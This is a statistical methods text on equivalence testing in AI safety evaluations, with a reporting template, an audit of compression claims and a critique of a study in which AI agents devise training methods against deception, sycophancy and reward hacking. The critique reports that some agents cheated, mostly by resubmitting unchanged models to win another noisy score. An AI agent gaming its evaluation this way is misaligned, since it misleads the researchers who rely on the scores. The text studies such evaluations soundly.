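The main objection is that ten benchmarks are too few to estimate τ precisely, so the result depends heavily on the prior. The developer's observed leads vary slightly less than chance alone would predict, so the best single estimate of τ is zero. But the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 1.6 pp, and with five benchmarks and the same observed spread it would be about 2.8 pp. A full analysis averages over the possible values of τ, weighting them by both the prior and the data. Two analysts with reasonable but different priors could therefore report quite different probabilities that A and B are alike on a new benchmark.

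For safety work, assuming that the true leads are normally distributed may be a bigger problem than the prior. Suppose B's worst result had been −5.0 pp instead of −1.8 because the new safeguard has a real gap in one area. Re-estimating τ from the ten leads and pooling would shrink the estimated loss to about 2.2 pp. Because the other nine benchmarks look fine, the model attributes part of the loss to chance.

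Defenders can reasonably reply that an analyst can repeat the calculation with several priors and report how much the answer changes. The analyst can also use a distribution with heavier tails, which shrinks the observed loss on a single extreme benchmark less, and can give cyberattack and sycophancy benchmarks separate averages. Analysing ten benchmarks separately also assumes that results on nine provide no information about the tenth, which is hard to believe when all ten measure harmful compliance.

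With only ten benchmarks, the release decision should probably still rest on the equivalence test of the average and the unpooled limits for each benchmark. The hierarchical model is more useful for predicting results on similar benchmarks, and for ranking many variants before running a fresh test on the best one.

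## Reporting a comparison and judging a published one

A release decision based on an equivalence test is easier to trust if outsiders can check the test. The table below lists what they need to know, with the developer's entries for A and B. The first four rows record decisions, so the developer should fill them in before scoring either model.

| What to report | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
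| Target of the claim | The two finished models, on items like those in the ten benchmarks |
| Margin and reason | 2 pp on the average: with 1,000 relevant requests a day, at most 20 extra harmful outputs, which the review team can handle. 5 pp on any one benchmark: a larger loss would stop the release |
| Primary comparison | B's pass rate minus A's, averaged over the ten benchmarks with equal weights, using TOST at the 5% level |
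| Planned items and runs | 5,000 items and one training run per method. At 12% discordance, power is 99% if the models are equal and 92% if they differ by 0.5 pp |
| Paired difference | B ahead by 0.4 pp (90% interval −0.4 to +1.2, 95% interval −0.6 to +1.4) |
| Discordance | 12%: only B's model passed 310 items, and only A's passed 290 |
| Each benchmark | B ahead on six and behind on four, with leads from −1.8 to +2.2 pp. The ten 90% intervals all lie between −4.3 and +4.7 pp |
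| Verdict | On average, equivalent within 2 pp, with no difference found. On each benchmark, equivalent within 5 pp |
| Item-level data | Both models' answers and grades for every item, with the prompts, settings and grader version |

This margin assumes a larger review team than before. With the earlier margin of 1 pp, the same data would be inconclusive. The claim about each benchmark needs no correction for multiple comparisons because all ten tests passed.

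The developer could summarize the result like this:

> Averaged over ten benchmarks, the model we trained with B passed 0.4 pp more items than the model we trained with A (90% interval −0.4 to +1.2). The two models are equivalent within our 2 pp margin, although they disagreed on 12% of items. We trained only one model with each method, so we cannot say whether the methods perform alike.

Readers would take the shorter sentence "A and B perform similarly across ten benchmarks" as a claim about the training methods, and the developer has reached no conclusion about those.

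The next table suggests wording for each verdict, using the four examples from the start.

| Verdict | Wording the data support | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Different only | "B's model passed 4.0 pp more items (95% interval 1.0 to 7.0)" | "B is the safer method" |
| Equivalent only | "The models are equivalent within 2 pp" | "The models behave identically" |
| Different and equivalent | "B's model is about 1 pp better, which is within our 2 pp margin" | "B's model is significantly better" |
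| Inconclusive | "We established neither a difference nor equivalence. The data exclude a difference of more than 4.5 pp" | "The models perform similarly" |

Singh proposes a shorter standard for compressed models: declare a margin, run the paired equivalence test, report the discordance rate beside the difference in scores, compare the number of items used with the number required, and release the item-level results. He applies it to his comparison of GPTQ and AWQ on 1,000 mathematics problems. An ordinary report would give only the two average scores, which are 0.6 percentage points apart. His also shows that 9.12% of the problems were solved only by the GPTQ version and 8.54% only by the AWQ version. Those additional figures required no new experiment.

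Even this example is missing the equivalence test. It gives a 95% interval for the difference, from −2.24 to +1.34 pp, but no test result at the 2 pp margin. A rough conversion puts the lower end of the 90% interval within 0.1 pp of the −2 pp limit, which is too close for a reader to tell whether the test would have passed.

### An audit of published equivalence claims

Singh also checked published claims against this standard. He searched method papers, model cards (documents that developers publish with a model) and vendor documentation for claims that a compressed model matched its original. He fixed the rules and the list of claims before calculating any verdicts. He later excluded one of the 17 candidates because the quotation he had recorded did not appear in the source.

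None of the remaining 16 sources declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number describing the result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept. None released item-level results for the tasks the claim was about, although three did for other tasks.

Singh could not assess five of the claims numerically. Four lacked information he needed, such as the number of items or the original model's score, and the fifth used a graded measure that his pass-or-fail calculation didn't cover. For two of these claims, which he describes as among the most cited in the field, the main evidence was a chart with no readable numbers.

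Ten of the other 11 evaluations were large enough for a 2 pp margin, so missing information was a more common problem in this sample than small evaluations. It is also easier to fix, since Singh estimates that the item-level results for a benchmark of a few thousand items would take up only a few megabytes.

The audit judged the evidence for each claim, not whether the claim was true, and Singh thinks several of the claims are very probably correct. It has other limits:

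- The 16 sources are not a representative sample, and Singh warns against treating the results as rates for the whole field.
- His rules covered only claims made in prose or table captions. Some model cards simply put two nearly equal scores side by side, which may give readers the same impression.
- Two separate language-model sessions extracted the details and Singh resolved their disagreements. No second person checked the classifications.
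- The discordance rates were his own estimates.

Taking a margin from the results can easily change a conclusion, even in a careful audit. In Singh's audit, for example, the count of evaluations that were too small went from one to five, then to four and back to one. The higher counts came from using each source's largest reported difference as its margin. Singh withdrew them because those differences were measured results, not standards that anyone had set, and he disclosed the whole sequence.

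The audit covered compression, so it doesn't show how often safety papers leave out a margin. Safety researchers can declare one, as Gringras did when he preregistered his 2 pp margin, but he describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

### Official guidance

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), addresses part of the problem. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the NIST publication criticizes evaluations that rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty. It uses generalized linear mixed models. For pass-or-fail items, such a model can estimate each AI model's performance while allowing for differences in item difficulty, and can show how much of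 the variation comes from each source. This helps mainly with the first row of the template, because researchers have to state whether their claim covers only the benchmark's own questions or similar questions too.

NIST has also drafted a guide to automated benchmark evaluations. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the guide as voluntary practices for three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Because the practices are voluntary, reviewers will still need to ask for anything a paper leaves out.

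### A safety study that reports similar performance

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can find training methods that correct problems such as deception and sycophancy. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods, used them to train small open models for about 30 minutes each, and revised the methods based on the benchmark scores. The study covered ten kinds of failure, with three to five safety benchmarks for each.

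On each benchmark, the study calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closes:

(new score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score).

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of this fraction across the benchmarks, so it is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve.

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction. They report similar performance from the two kinds of run, but the results section gives no equivalence margin and no interval for the difference. A chart shows a separate 95% band for each kind of run, whereas judging equivalence requires an interval for the difference.

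Readers can still use the number of runs to estimate what margin the data could support. With 30 runs per intervention and a standard deviation of s between runs, the 90% interval for the difference extends about 1.67 × s × √(2/30), or 0.43s, on each side.

| Standard deviation between runs | Half-width of the 90% interval | Margin with 80% power if truly equal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.2 points | 4 points |
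| 10 points | 4.3 points | 8 points |
| 20 points | 8.6 points | 15 points |

Charts in an earlier release, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), give some idea of how much scores vary. In the main experiment, the best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking. If the 60 runs scored about as well as the best method for each failure, the differences between failures alone would give a standard deviation of about 22 points. An analysis that pooled runs across failures then could not establish equivalence within a margin smaller than about 9 points, even if the averages were identical.

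Both kinds of run covered each failure equally often, so they can be compared within each failure, which would remove the variation between failures. The equivalence margin the data could support would then depend on how much repeated runs on the same failure vary, which can be calculated from the individual scores. Results for single failures are much weaker because each failure has only one to seven runs of each kind. With seven runs of each and a standard deviation of 10 points, the 90% interval would extend about 9.5 points on each side of the estimated difference.

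Even a precise result would be hard to interpret, because the two kinds of run may have ended up testing much the same methods. The agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try, and all of them read the same literature. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas. The agents' methods were more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. If the two kinds of run converged in this way, their final scores would probably be similar whether or not the human ideas were any good. Chen and colleagues say that comparing the two kinds of run tests only whether it matters who sets the initial direction, not whether human ideas help.

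This comparison is therefore inconclusive unless someone calculates the interval and justifies a margin. A fair summary is that the study detected no benefit from human-written starting ideas in 30 runs of each kind. The stronger claim in its heading is that human-guided directions "do not lead to stronger performance", although the claim in the text is only that current agents may not need such guidance.

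### A capability check that large losses can pass

The study also has to show that its methods do not damage the models' general abilities. It rejects a method if the trained model's 95% interval on any of three capability benchmarks lies entirely below the untrained model's. To fail, the model must lose more than the half-widths of the two intervals added together:

1.96 × (√(p(1 − p)/n) + √(q(1 − q)/n)),

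where p and q are the scores before and after training and n is the number of items. The table shows the largest observed loss that would pass.

| Benchmark | Items | Starting from 80% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 300 | 9.7 pp | 11.2 pp |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 200 | 12.0 pp | 13.7 pp |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 200 | 12.0 pp | 13.7 pp |

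Chen and colleagues give a similar limit of roughly 11 to 13 points. A method whose true loss equals the limit would pass about half the time on that benchmark.

The check is weaker than an ordinary significance test, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the scores differ significantly. If the intervals are equally wide, they stop overlapping only when p is below about 0.006. For example, a fall from 60% to 48% on 200 items would pass the check, even though an unpaired test gives p = 0.015. If the results were paired by item and 20% of the pairs were discordant, a loss of about 6 percentage points would be significant.

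This matters because the reported methods did lower benchmark scores. IFEval scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12.0 pp in five cases, and the method for reward hacking also lost 10 pp on GSM8K. Several of these losses are just below the limit, as one might expect when a search tries many methods and the check rejects only those that exceed it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". In the abstract of the earlier release, they wrote that the methods worked while "preserving" general capability. In the later version they wrote "largely preserving", which is more accurate but still somewhat overstates how well the methods preserve instruction-following.

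A paired non-inferiority test with a declared margin, such as 5 percentage points, would be a better check. If the paired results differed on 20% of items, a method that caused no loss would need about 500 items to pass this test 80% of the time. The study used 200 IFEval items.

### Ten out of ten and seven out of seven

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on safety benchmarks that the agents had never seen. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model. The sign test gives p = 0.002, and the 95% interval for the chance of improvement on such a failure runs from 69% to 100%. This is good evidence that the methods usually do better than no intervention, but the tally doesn't measure the size of the improvement. The ten failures involved only five base models, so the evidence could be as weak as 5 wins out of 5 (p = 0.0625).

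IFEval scores also fell in all ten cases. A reader who accepts the first tally as evidence of a safety gain should also accept this one as evidence of worse instruction following.

The agents' best method also beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which researchers had proposed ideas. A sign test would give p = 0.016, but it assumes even odds. That assumption doesn't hold here because, for each failure, the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods and the researchers submitted between one and seven ideas. If every method and idea for a given failure had the same chance of scoring highest, the agents would still win on all seven failures about 77% of the time.

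Chen and colleagues similarly warn that the agents' result is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. They also decline to treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas. If each score had a chance error of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 8 points too high. The agents' smallest lead was about 14 points, so luck could explain a good part of it but probably not all.

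The study flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to get another noisy score, and one of those resubmissions ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted.

The tally therefore supports the claim that agents that can try many methods and learn from the scores find better ones than researchers who each submit an idea once. Chen and colleagues interpret it similarly. The tally does not show that a typical idea from an agent is better than a typical idea from a researcher. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 10.9 hours.

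### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can ask most of these questions without access to the data.

| Question | Sign that something is wrong |
|---|---|
| Is the claim about two models or two methods? | The conclusion names the methods, but the study trained one model with each |
| What margin did the researchers use, and why? | They give no margin, or justify it only with their own results |
| What evidence supports the word "similar"? | A p-value above 0.05, overlapping error bars or an even tally of wins |
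| Could the evaluation have established equivalence? | With equal scores, the 90% interval would still be wider than the margin |
| Could the benchmark have revealed a difference? | Nearly every score is close to 0% or 100%, or there is no unprotected model for comparison |
| Did the two interventions remain different in practice? | Both groups were free to adopt the same methods |
| How often did the models disagree on individual items? | The paper gives only two pass rates |
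| Does the average hide a large loss? | There are no results for each benchmark or model |
| What did the researchers count as independent? | Repeated answers, or runs that share a base model, count as separate evidence |
| Did the grader treat both models equally? | Nobody checked a sample of each model's answers by hand |
| How many methods or prompts did the researchers try? | The winner's score comes from the same items they used to choose it |
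| How did they show that capability survived? | The check rejects a method only when the loss is statistically clear |
| Can someone else repeat the analysis? | The item-level results are missing, or cover different tasks |
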